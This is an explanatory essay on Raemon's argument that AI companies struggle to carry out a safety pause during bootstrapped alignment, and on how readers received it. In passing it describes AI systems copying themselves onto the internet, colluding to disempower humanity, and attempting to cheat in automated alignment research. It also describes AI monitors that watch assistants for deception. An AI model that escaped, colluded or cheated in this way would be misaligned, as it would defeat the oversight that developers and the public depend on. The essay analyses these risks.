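# Raemon's "Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" Is Organizationally Hard: The Argument and Its Reception

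## The plan Raemon examined and the step it left unstated

*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* is an essay about a management problem at companies that develop artificial intelligence. Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, posted it on 17 March 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people who worry about the risks of AI publish their work. He is on the team that runs the site.

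Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system, meaning how to make it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. One popular plan is to have weaker AI systems help develop alignment methods, apply those methods to somewhat stronger systems, and repeat. Raemon calls such plans “carefully bootstrapped alignment”. He argues that they require both good techniques and a company that is able to slow down and, if necessary, stop.

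Raemon wrote for people inside AI companies: founders of small ones, heads of large ones, and researchers and managers with little say over strategy. He had talked with technical researchers and middle managers at such companies, who agreed that the organisational side was hard but seemed to him to feel less urgency about planning for it. These conversations were private, and he doesn't say how many he had, so readers can't tell how common the attitude was. He argues that a company needs what he calls organisational adequacy, the ability to carry out a safety plan consistently, including the decision to stop.

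### The four steps

Raemon reduces the plan to four steps:

1. Build weak AI that helps researchers find techniques for aligning stronger AI.
2. Raise the AI's power gradually, with a collection of techniques to keep it aligned or at least constrained, and use each stronger version for more alignment research.
3. Run the organisation so that it really does apply those techniques every time. If the next version would be too dangerous, pause until there is a better solution.
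4. Arrive at powerful, aligned AGI and do something useful with it.

Raemon says that people who describe such plans typically assume the organisational step without stating it. He uses "pause" to mean that the company stops developing or using more capable systems until the safety questions are resolved, with no set end date.

Most of the debate Raemon had seen was about technique, such as whether a weaker AI can help with the hardest parts of alignment and whether safeguards will still work on a system much more intelligent than their designers. He assumes for the sake of argument that the techniques work and asks what the company would then have to look like. This makes his case easier to judge, since a reader can doubt that weak AI will ever align strong AI and still agree that a company trying it needs to be able to stop. But the assumption also obscures a technical question that stopping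 depends on, which is whether the company's tests will reveal the danger in time.

### Where the plan came from

Raemon first heard the plan from Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, in a 2022 talk at an effective altruism conference in London. In Raemon's paraphrase, which is mostly from memory, several AI research assistants work on alignment while other AI systems watch them, and one another, for signs of deception or other odd behaviour. Staff test the assistants and the watchers before trusting either further. Raemon later added a note to the essay recommending a post by Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt as a more accurate account.

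His other source was OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), in which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the company's plan. The plan starts with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and OpenAI trains the model towards the ones they prefer. People liked the resulting model, InstructGPT, better than an ordinary model a hundred times larger. But the method relies on people being able to tell good answers from bad, and they will struggle with tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. OpenAI therefore also trained models to help the judges. On one summarising task, people given a model's criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws. Finally, OpenAI wanted AI systems to do alignment research, with human researchers spending more and more of their time reviewing it.

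That proposal depends mainly on two claims. The first is that checking alignment research is much easier than producing it. The second is that a fairly narrow system, at human level in the relevant fields, can produce this research and is easier to align than a general one. Leike and his co-authors conceded that the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use without better alignment. They also warned that a sudden jump in capability could make lessons from current models useless. All the limitations they listed concern research. They did not discuss who would decide whether to train the next model, on what evidence, or what would happen in the company if the decision was no.

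LessWrong readers questioned Leike on the technical side of his *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* in December 2022. One commenter pointed out that Google Docs also helps with alignment research, but nobody calls it a plan for solving alignment. A system that does the research itself may need to reason about how to bring about distant goals, and such reasoning could make it dangerous. Leike replied that one could ask how much of this reasoning 95 or 99 per cent of the work requires. Raemon sets aside technical disputes of this kind.

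Raemon doesn't claim that every company had the same plan. He thought Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, framed the problem quite differently, but that its plan ran into similar difficulties in the end.

### The question before each increase in power

At every increase in capability, Raemon wants the decision-makers to ask whether the next generation of systems is safe to run. He regards this as central to the plan having any chance of working, and he did not think that Shlegeris or OpenAI had said it explicitly. His examples of what could go wrong are deliberately varied:

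- An AI copies itself onto the internet and slowly gathers resources or improves itself.
- AI systems begin to collude with one another to disempower humanity.
- Society drifts into a slow catastrophe by getting what it measures in place of what it wants.
- An AI simulates conscious beings, which may suffer.
- Something happens that nobody has thought of.

Any one of these would be enough, so ruling one out still leaves the others. Raemon notes that someone who feels sure AI will never leap ahead overnight still has to ask whether a slower runaway could begin unnoticed, or what happens when millions of people use the system. As an invented example, if a company put the chance of each of five independent failures at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

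Raemon argues that somebody has to see it as their job to think hard about these questions, and that an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility each time. He also argues that everyone with power in the company must treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties. This includes engineers, because those who do much of the intellectual work could take their insights to a competitor. Without this shared readiness to stop, he thinks a team's plan amounts to “build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome”.

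Some of the logic appears in a post by Scott Garrabrant that Raemon lists as related reading. If a process could never produce a "no", its "yes" carries no information, so a safety review that always ends in approval is no evidence of safety, however careful the paperwork. This supports the demand for a real possibility of stopping, but it doesn't show that *everyone* must be ready to stop. Taken literally, that condition is close to unattainable in a company of any size. A weaker version seems sufficient for the argument: the people willing to stop must be numerous and senior enough that the rest can't undo the decision by resisting it or leaving.

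Raemon's model is the high reliability organization (HRO), such as a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier, which does complex, dangerous work with very few serious failures. In the rest of his case, he argues that AI companies are far from that standard and would find it hard to carry out a pause.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed requirements for AGI projects in reply to a researcher who asked what a good project would look like. The list appeared on LessWrong five years later as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). The requirements are trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, strong operational security, commitment to the common good, an “alignment mindset”, and enough resources to stay ahead of less cautious rivals. Yudkowsky graded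 each on a scale that rises from “token” through “improving” to “adequate”. For example, a project's command is “adequate” only if every board member understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is.

The standards are severe because Yudkowsky thought a leading project would probably spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even one decisive, protective task. Throughout that year, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. The project would have to leave its most valuable possession unused. Raemon asks for the same restraint, though he worries less about spies and leaks and more about ordinary staff who want to get on with their work.

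The LessWrong user Akash posted the nearer precedent, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, on 30 December 2022, less than three months before Raemon's essay. Akash listed six things that all have to go right for OpenAI's plan to work and judged how well OpenAI had covered each.

| What has to happen | Akash's judgement of OpenAI's coverage |
|---|---|
| Build an AI assistant that can help with alignment research | Adequate |
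| Use it mainly for alignment, and slow other research when necessary | Inadequate |
| Evaluate the alignment strategies it proposes | Unclear |
| Decide when it is acceptable to scale up to a stronger assistant | Unaddressed |
| Use powerful, aligned AI to end the period of acute risk | Unaddressed |
| Work out what future humanity wants, and use AI to reach it | Unaddressed |

The decision about scaling up is the same as Raemon's organisational step. Akash asked who at OpenAI would decide whether to build the next model after one that sped up research, and by what procedure. He also described how a well-meaning researcher might wrongly decide to go ahead, reasoning that the current assistant doubles the speed of alignment research, a slightly larger one might multiply it by ten, and every model so far has been safe. Each of these premises may be true at the time. Akash concluded that the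 plan would need an unusually strong safety culture, meaning shared habits and beliefs that make staff follow the purpose of safety rules as well as their wording.

Others had noticed the gap before Raemon made it his whole subject. He treated it as a problem of running a company, and he drew evidence from his own years of management and from other dangerous industries.

### The plan in 2026

OpenAI is still pursuing the idea. It set up a team called Superalignment to work on it in July 2023, and now describes the goal in more ambitious terms. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), says the company's top priority is building an automated AI researcher and “iterating with it on the alignment problem”. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company already has an automated “research intern” that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction,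 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have the full researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on safety and alignment too.

The most detailed experiments come from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Researchers asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one without holding it back, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a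 production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

By August Anthropic had come closer to the literal plan. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score within 60 hours, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it may one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. Attempts at cheating appeared in 39 of the project's about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

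These results bear on OpenAI's old claim that checking research is easier than producing it. Anthropic now suspects that evaluation could become the main bottleneck, since AI can generate and run experiments so cheaply. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular model better aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents have done the first two, but in its studies people chose the problems and the measures of success. A company that asks whether its next model is safe to run relies heavily on conceptual work.

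According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind contrasted its strategy with OpenAI's in 2025 and treated automated alignment research as a supporting tool, not the central goal. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team now works on aligning current Gemini models partly because near-future versions might themselves drive AI research.

OpenAI, at least, has now put in writing the step that Raemon found missing in 2023. The company says that its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and that it will slow or stop work on any system it finds it cannot safeguard well enough.

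## Why Raemon expects companies to fail at slowing down

In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, Raemon lists reasons why a company can sincerely intend to stop and still fail. Most of them are familiar to anyone who has managed people. He then looks at hospitals and biology laboratories to see how hard it is to make an organisation careful.

### The obstacles inside a company

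Raemon expects staff who doubt the danger to evade safety rules or to goodhart them, which means meeting a rule or measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Working carefully is annoying, and each check takes time they could spend getting results, with no benefit that they can see. For instance, an engineer who has to test a model for dangerous abilities could choose tests it is sure to pass. A company can try to hire only people who take the risk seriously, or to train the others, but he thinks both are difficult. The doubters also have a point, since many security procedures are only for show and some engineers have already suffered from overzealous testing. So the company has to find checks that really help and give its staff good reason to believe in them.

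Someone also has to notice when it is time to pause. The dangers are subtle, and Raemon thinks that even well-informed people miss what they aren't actively looking for. Noticing a danger is even harder when it would mean abandoning a major plan.

If leaders do notice the danger and call a halt, they still have to decide what their staff will do. As a manager, Raemon found it hard to think while people waited for his direction, and he sees no good option here. Telling staff to stop everything is demotivating. If they find their own work, they may keep making the AI more capable without supervision. Giving them new tasks takes attention that managers need for the dangerous system. Even if there is a plan for what product staff will do during a pause, those who haven't heard of it may fear for their jobs and pressure managers not to prepare for one. Raemon has seen managers put off decisions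 they knew were right because the conversations were awkward and tense.

Researchers who disagree with a pause can resign and continue the work elsewhere. If the people who leave are the ones advancing the field, the pause may only move the dangerous work to a less careful company. Contracts could in theory bar staff from joining a competitor, but Raemon doubts that this works well, so he counts engineers among those who must be ready to stop.

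All this assumes that the company has adopted the plan. Its safety staff may set up a slow, careful project while the teams that build products and larger models never accept the idea and carry on as before.

Nearly all of these obstacles come from the incentives of staff and managers within one company. Raemon discusses competition between companies mainly in a follow-up comment, warning that a company can speed up a race without publicising anything, because rivals who know it is doing advanced work will fear missing out. Internal pressures may also distract the company from chances to calm the race. Leaving competition out of the main argument makes that argument more robust in one way, because the obstacles would exist even if the company had no rivals, except for resignations, which require another employer. But Raemon says little about a chief executive whose whole staff is willing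 to stop but whose investors are not.

### Whether one failure is enough

Raemon warns that a company can succeed at all but one of these things and still cause a catastrophe. The obstacles suggest five requirements: staff follow the rules, leaders notice the danger, the company stops and stays stopped, key researchers don't take the work elsewhere, and the product and scaling teams comply. The arithmetic works as it did for the five dangers. If, purely as an illustration, each requirement holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is

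0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so a company that looks 90 per cent reliable on every count would fail about four times in ten.

Independence is the doubtful assumption here. A strong shared culture would help with all five requirements at once, so the successes would tend to come together. Imagine that four companies in five have such a culture and meet each requirement with probability 0.98, while the remaining one manages only 0.58. The average for each requirement is still 0.9, but the chance that a company picked at random meets all five is now

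0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.58⁵ ≈ 0.74

The highest possible figure is 0.9, if the five always succeed or fail together. This supports Raemon's emphasis on culture. It also means anyone who treats his obstacles as independent will overestimate the risk at a company with a good culture.

The plan calls for a decision at every increase in power, so a company has to get through this more than once. With four independent decisions, 0.59 would fall to 0.12. Raemon says one failure can be enough, but often it won't be, because a lapse does little harm unless the next system is dangerous, and colleagues sometimes catch one another's mistakes. For example, a reviewer may notice that an engineer has chosen easy tests.

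### What reliable organisations do

Raemon holds companies to the standard of high reliability organizations (HROs). HROs don't depend on experienced staff. For example, many of the crew on a nuclear aircraft carrier are 18-year-olds with six months' training. But he notes that researchers have found few good examples of HROs apart from these carriers, nuclear power plants and airports. He thinks this is partly because HROs haven't been studied enough, but mostly because the world isn't very good at reliability.

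He had spent about ten hours on this literature for an earlier set of rough notes, *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022). His main source was a summary of *Managing the Unexpected*, a book in which the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe set out five principles:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** A near miss is a sign that something is wrong, even though nobody got hurt.
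- **Reluctance to simplify.** Staff look for root causes and distrust convenient labels. At NASA, people classed damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a maintenance-level “tile problem” and so played down its importance.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** People watch what is actually happening, which may differ from what the plan predicted.
- **Commitment to resilience.** The organisation trains for surprises and keeps some resources free to deal with them.
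- **Deference to expertise.** The person who knows most about a problem decides what to do, whatever their rank.

Raemon thought some of these practices, such as tracking failures and refusing to oversimplify, would transfer to AI companies. He was less sure about deference to expertise, since the people most skilled at designing AI may not be the ones who think hardest about how it could go wrong. He saw a more basic mismatch in that a power plant does roughly the same thing every day and a mistake there soon causes an accident, while AI researchers keep doing new things and may not discover their mistakes for a long time.

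### Evidence from hospitals

Raemon's only figures on how long it takes an organisation to deliberately become reliable came from hospitals. He reproduced a graph from Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa, showing a "serious safety event rate" that fell over about eight years of management effort. He admitted he didn't know what the rate meant.

Cincinnati Children's, in *Serious Safety Events*, explains a standard version of the measure. A serious safety event is a departure from expected practice followed by death, moderate or severe permanent harm, or significant temporary harm. The rate, which the hospital calculates over a rolling 12 months, is

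rate = 10,000 × (serious safety events ÷ adjusted patient days)

Adjusted patient days are days of inpatient care plus an equivalent amount for outpatients. As a hypothetical example, three events in 200,000 adjusted patient days give a rate of 0.15 per 10,000. With so few events, reclassifying one changes the rate by a third.

The study behind the graph appears to be Cropper, Harb and colleagues' *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system* (2018). Genesis introduced safety rounds, oversight teams, short safety meetings, coaches, awards for staff who caught problems, training, and a "red rule", which in hospitals means a rule that staff must follow without exception. Serious events fell steadily over nine years, while staff reported more safety successes. Cropper and colleagues inferred from these two trends that the programme had worked. But they studied only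 Genesis, four of the five authors worked there, and its own risk specialists and managers investigated the incidents. The goodharting that Raemon fears in AI companies could therefore have happened at Genesis too. He had already raised this possibility in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, where he found it hard to believe that the number of events had dropped to zero. MercyOne's *Awards, Honors and Accreditations* lists zero serious safety events at Genesis, now part of MercyOne, for the financial years 2017, 2019 and 2020, but has no entry for 2018.

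Raemon mainly used the graph to estimate how long such a change takes. A company that began in 2023 and needed eight years would finish in 2031, and he quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as giving even odds of AGI by 2030. Fortune (2025) reports that Legg's median date has been earlier, 2028, for decades. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, that date is for minimal AGI, a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, three to six years later. On that view the company would become reliable about three years after minimal AGI and perhaps just in time for full AGI.

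Raemon suspected that the graph exaggerated the improvement, but he still thought it suggested a lower bound on the time needed. Other hospitals report faster progress. Yale New Haven Health's *YNHH achieves major milestone on HRO journey* reports that Yale New Haven Hospital cut serious safety events by 80 per cent in about four years after starting in 2014. But hospital staff don't want to harm patients, and they can usually see when they have. Raemon expects the change to be harder in AI, where the dangers are less clear. AI companies may have fewer settled habits to undo, though, because they are younger and smaller than hospital systems.

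There is little independent evidence that such programmes work. Veazie, Peterson and Bourne, in *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (2020), found better outcomes in health systems that had adopted HRO principles, but rated the evidence as low. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, found 11 eligible studies published since 2016. Most linked HRO practices to fewer medication errors and falls, or to staff who felt freer to report problems. The results on serious safety events conflict. In 32 children's hospitals, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.52 in three years. At one veterans' hospital, near misses that could have caused grave harm fell by more than half over a similar period, but serious events did not change.

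Only one of the 11 studies had a comparison group. In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 veterans' facilities that started an HRO programme in 2019 with 121 others. Staff at the 18 reported more incidents, and their scores on parts of a safety culture survey improved more. The two groups did not differ in serious safety events. The comparison could have missed a real effect, because the other 121 facilities started the programme themselves in 2020 and 2021, and because serious events are rare.

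American hospitals as a whole are still far less reliable than aircraft carriers. The Joint Commission's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* cites a 2022 federal estimate that about one in four patients may suffer harm during a hospital stay. Hospitals can apparently become safer in three or four years, faster than Raemon supposed. But he asks AI companies to become highly reliable, and it is much less clear that an ordinary organisation can do that in eight years, or at all.

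### Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses

Raemon thought biology laboratories might be a better comparison, especially those doing gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities, sometimes including the ability to spread more easily. A former laboratory worker told him that the field has many rules, with stricter ones for more dangerous experiments. But following them takes time and is inconvenient, so workers generally put in as little effort on safety as they can get away with, and the heads of laboratories argue for the lowest safety category they can justify.

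This single conversation can't show how common such behaviour is. Raemon also wrote that covid had fairly likely come from a laboratory leak, and concluded that the precautions had been too weak to stop a pandemic. That conclusion depends on there having been a leak, which is disputed. The worker's account of the incentives doesn't depend on where covid came from. Raemon added that safety at AI companies was far below that in biology laboratories, but he gave no evidence for the comparison.

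Raemon later talked to more people in biology, who told him that some of the rules are stricter than they need to be. One requires workers to wash their hands for 15 minutes if they get something on them. People who know what they are handling conclude that such rules exist to protect the institution from blame, and come to see them as pointless delays. He suggested separating the rules that definitely matter from the others, so that staff don't learn to ignore both.

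A commenter described a laboratory where their wife had worked with covid and other viruses in a positive-pressure suit. Staff had about a month of safety training and had to pass an exam before entering. They still put off replacing filters and batteries when the suit alerted them, and worked through the night to finish experiments. The commenter thought people relaxed because nothing bad had happened so far. If this is typical, hiring people who believe in the danger won't be enough, because these workers knew the danger and grew careless anyway.

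### Culture, process and the top three priorities

Raemon thinks that leaders of AI companies rank organisational adequacy among their top seven priorities. He wants it in the top three, and predicts that otherwise companies won't achieve it and will cause a catastrophe.

Raemon's first reason is that an organisation can't have many priorities. If leaders name ten, they will neglect several. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, describe something similar in hospitals, which suffer "project fatigue" because so many problems need attention. Raemon has also found that changing a culture takes long and active involvement, partly because leaders have to notice when they have created a slightly wrong culture and correct it. The work also needs an owner with authority, who doesn't have to be the chief executive but must have the chief executive's clear support. Raemon doesn't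 say the work must be the top priority, because a successful AGI company also needs excellent researchers and other kinds of operational skill.

Raemon calls the problem one of culture more than process because people can follow every step of a process and still defeat its purpose. A rule may require a safety review before each training run, but it can't make the reviewers look for problems. Staff who accept the purpose of the review will also act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and a company building something new should expect many of those.

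Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, offer some support for this. They asked 25 American children's hospitals to rate their own leadership, safety culture and process improvement, and compared the ratings with rates of patient harm, such as infections and falls. Each extra point for safety culture was associated with 37 per cent lower odds of being in a worse quartile for harm. The scores for leadership, process improvement and overall reliability showed no significant link. But with only 25 hospitals and four scores, one significant result could be due to chance. The estimate for process improvement also pointed towards less harm, so the study doesn't establish that culture matters more than process improvement.

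Raemon also doesn't think that good intentions make a culture reliable. He described talking to someone who considered Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, adequate in his sense of the word. Raemon disagreed because Lightcone moves fast and sometimes breaks things. It once took down the site's front page with faulty code on Petrov Day, which commemorates a Soviet officer who averted a possible nuclear war. Such mistakes are tolerable for a website, but he said Lightcone would have to change its culture significantly if it decided to build AGI, even though its people already care about the risk.

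Raemon concedes that ranking organisational adequacy among the top three priorities is a strong claim and that he may not be able to argue for it persuasively, especially to readers whose experience differs from his. He bases it on a decade of trying to bring about difficult cultural changes. His reasons support making organisational adequacy one of a small number of priorities, but they don't show that the number should be three. One commenter thought it should rank first.

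### Advice to founders, leaders and staff

Raemon advises founders of AI companies, and people who run small ones, to stay small until they are confident that they have a good culture and a plan for preserving it as they grow. He points out that many valuable startups stayed small for a long time, though he doesn't discuss whether a small company could afford to train the most capable models.

Raemon thinks leaders of a large company without a high-reliability culture should make changing its culture an explicit priority, and start now. He expects this to take more work than in a small company, because more people will resist. He gives no sequence of steps, and says the right next action depends on the company. He invited people at AI companies to tell him what was stopping them, and was considering making the problem his main project.

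Ordinary researchers and managers may have little influence over strategy, but Raemon thinks they can still improve the culture around them. He suggests starting with communication between departments and between levels of the hierarchy, which he expects to be poor in most large companies. Better communication is useful even if the company never makes reliability a priority.

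## Objections, rival remedies and the LessWrong 2023 Review

Most commenters on *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* accepted that a company would find it difficult to stop, but they disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted regulators to force companies to be careful, while others wanted to change who inside a company can say no.

### Regulation from outside

One commenter thought Raemon had described the problems of self-regulation well but had overlooked why companies become careful. The commenter argued that laws create a risk of fines and public embarrassment, and companies respond by setting up risk departments and making particular people responsible. They predicted that nearly every company with highly developed risk management would turn out to be subject to government rules. They expected this to hold for most HROs, for biomedical research and for banks in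 most large economies outside the United States. They concluded that pure self-regulation of AI companies was probably futile.

The pattern may be real without regulation being its cause. Governments tend to regulate industries whose accidents are visible and frightening, and those accidents also give managers their own reasons to be careful. Chip design is a possible counterexample, since another commenter who had worked in that industry described very thorough testing there, mainly because too many faults can ruin a company. That outside pressure comes from the market, which is unlikely to make AI companies as careful because customers can't punish a company for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

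In a comment about biology laboratories, Raemon wrote that he would like AI development to go more slowly everywhere, so imposing many restrictions didn't seem obviously crazy to him. But he thought this could work only as outside regulation, not as a way to build a company's culture, and that even then senseless rules would provoke a backlash. He also thought that even the best rules he could imagine, run by real bureaucracies, would not make AGI development safe, and that anyone who planned to build AGI eventually would need an organisation significantly better than those rules required.

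He didn't describe the rules he had in mind, so this is hard to test, but it fits his view that rules alone can't make reviewers look for trouble. The two positions are compatible. A law that bound every company would make caution less of a disadvantage, which could make it easier for a chief executive to start the cultural work that Raemon wants.

Another commenter wanted AI researchers to move into larger, slower and more bureaucratic organisations with mandatory oversight, but saw no way to bring that about. This conflicts with Raemon's advice to stay small. The commenter guessed that the final breakthrough to AGI was four or five times as likely to come from a big laboratory as from a small group or an individual, which gives small groups and individuals a 17 to 20 per cent chance. An excited inventor outside the big companies might publish the discovery before anyone had considered keeping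 it secret, and a good culture at those companies would not prevent that.

### How many priorities a company can have

Raemon wanted organisational adequacy to be one of a company's top three priorities. One reader replied that the situation was worse than that, because a company gets only one top priority. Any other top priority would override organisational adequacy too often, but a company that put organisational adequacy first probably wouldn't get off the ground. On this view, the plan may be impossible for any company that has to compete.

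The reader cited a Twitter thread by Dan Luu, a software engineer. Luu described leaders who were afraid to tell their staff both to ship quickly and to improve reliability. They expected staff to use each goal as an excuse for failing at the other, and the company to achieve neither.

Raemon agreed with Luu's point, though he said he did see organisations succeed at several things at once. He suggested that leaders can communicate only one top priority to employees, while a small leadership team can pursue more. He added that even the leaders should treat anything outside their top five as more or less abandoned, and anything outside their top three as in serious danger of being abandoned. He also wondered whether "priority" was the right word, and thought he might rewrite the post.

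This concession creates a problem for the rest of his argument. He needs staff throughout the company to accept the purpose of the safety rules, but if they hear about only one priority, it may well be shipping. A fixed limit might suit his purpose better than ranking safety among other priorities. An airline can tell its staff that punctuality comes first and still ground every aircraft that fails an inspection, as long as nobody may relax an inspection to keep a flight on time.

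### Testers with the power to refuse

The commenter from the chip industry had also worked on self-driving cars and helped invent some of the testing methods used in both fields. This commenter thought these industries were a better model for AI than HROs. Both industries create something new in stages while trying very hard to avoid faults, and a failed project can waste a few billion dollars.

Such companies often have a design team and a separate verification team, which may be larger. The verification team has an incentive to find as many important faults as possible each day with the computing power it has. It keeps an up-to-date test plan and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough to use. Senior managers, including the chief executive, then review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait, or release a reduced version.

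A self-driving car, for example, may at first drive only in a few areas, in good weather and at certain times of day. Before widening these limits, the company expands its safety case and tests the new conditions, mostly in simulation. The commenter admitted that this picture was slightly idealised and that the industry was still working out its methods, and was not sure that carefully bootstrapped alignment would work at all.

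This model deals with two of Raemon's difficulties. Chip designers, like AI researchers but unlike power plant staff, keep doing something new, and a separate team that gets credit for finding faults has much less reason to choose easy tests. The option of a reduced release also helps, since managers who are unwilling to halt completely may accept a smaller step.

The comparison is weaker for recognising faults. Chip designers can usually check a chip's output against a specification. Nobody has such a specification for an aligned AI, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once it has more power. The verification team also supplies only evidence, so the executives can still overrule it.

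Two other proposals would let staff stop work. One commenter said that heavily regulated manufacturers have quality engineers whose only job is to check every proposed change against the rules, and who can veto it. AI companies could hire such people from other industries, but they would need a workable set of AI safety rules to apply. Another reader suggested a "stop work authority", which in some industries lets any employee halt work that seems unsafe. Raemon called this his dream, but thought AI companies were several steps away from it.

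A quality engineer can enforce a rule against a reluctant manager but has little guidance when a danger is new. An ordinary employee with the right to stop work can act on a danger that no rule mentions, but has to be willing to annoy colleagues and perhaps delay a major release. This second remedy therefore depends on the culture it is supposed to support.

Another commenter pointed to a guideline from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, on planning for the shutdown of an AI application. Under the guideline, organisations should record who would carry out the shutdown, how they would make up for the lost service, and how it would affect the people involved. The guideline covers applications already in use, but a similar document for halting a model's development could reassure staff who fear losing their jobs in a pause.

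### Technical checks in place of culture

In a December 2024 discussion of another plan to align strong AI with weaker AI, one reader cited Raemon's post as a reason to doubt that developers would go slowly enough. The plan's defender agreed about the difficulty but thought cultural change was the wrong solution, because it takes too long and people make mistakes anyway. The defender proposed instead that an AI examine every job researchers submit to the company's training computers and reject those that might produce a dangerous system, that outside specialists evaluate each model before release, and that the government supervise any organisation with enough computing power.

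An automatic check runs at any hour and isn't subject to boredom, unlike the laboratory staff who put off changing their filters. But people still have to decide what counts as dangerous and how much risk the check should tolerate, and someone will have the authority to switch it off. A company under pressure can relax its settings as easily as it can ignore a reviewer. In 2023, a commenter hoped that language models could keep track of what everyone in a company was doing, and doubted only that people would listen to the models.

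It is also unclear how much such a check could detect. A check on future training jobs would have to identify dangers that nobody has yet described well, whereas researchers have made most progress on problems they can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten such problems and warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

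### The company that pauses alone

If a careful company stops while its rivals continue, a less careful one may take the lead. Even some people who want AI development to slow down share this worry, so they would prefer a pause that binds everyone.

The strength of the objection depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead and how much worse the rival would be. A commenter on Raemon's later post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025) estimated, with very low confidence, that a well-run one-year pause might reduce the risk of catastrophe from around 40 per cent to 20 per cent, compared with a token effort. The estimate was for a moderately competent organisation that takes the risk somewhat seriously.

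Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rival would bring a risk of 60 per cent, and that the pause gives it the lead with probability *q*. The risk with a pause is then

0.2 × (1 − *q*) + 0.6 × *q* = 0.2 + 0.4*q*

which is below 40 per cent as long as *q* is less than one half. If the rival's risk were also 40 per cent, pausing would be better unless the company was certain to lose its lead. So the objection is strong for a company with a narrow lead over a much more reckless competitor, and fairly weak otherwise.

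The commenter also defined a pause more loosely than Raemon did. It could mean putting half of the company's computing power and researchers on safety for two years, which would slow progress by roughly one year. Managers would find that easier than an indefinite halt, since everyone would still have work to do. This kind of pause would not be enough if the safety questions took longer to answer.

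### Whether a good organisation would be enough

Critics of bootstrapping don't accept Raemon's assumption that the techniques will work. They object that companies are relying on an untried method to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, when a failure could kill everyone. They also complain that companies don't admit in their published plans how risky this is or say that a coordinated slowdown would be better. A company that understates the danger makes it harder to reach the agreement that would let it stop.

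The same critics doubt that companies would follow the plan even if they could. AI companies assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable and only a small share to alignment, so they will probably divide their AI researchers the same way. A company with human-level AI might have a competitor only a few months behind, and could use competition as an excuse, as it does now. One reply is that a fixed share may be enough, because if a company always spends 5 per cent of its resources on alignment, the AI systems doing that work will improve along with the systems they have to align. Alignment research may also need less computing power than capabilities research, though some of it is very expensive. Neither side has shown how large the share would have to be.

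The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and thinks there is “a real shot” at success. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or with formal mathematics. Automating this work could help with the rest of alignment research and could also produce evidence of danger that persuades a company to hold back. Such evidence would help companies notice when it is time to pause, which Raemon described as difficult.

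But Carlsmith also lists ways to fail that have little to do with technique. For example, a company might have AI capable of excellent alignment research but give the work too little time, computing power, staff or attention from its leaders. He considers these failures extremely serious and has no clever answer to them, except that people have to do the work and make time for it. He thinks restraint in building more capable AI remains very important even after alignment research has been automated. He also accepts that the plan could make people complacent or give companies cover for dangerous development, but he doesn't think this makes it a bad plan.

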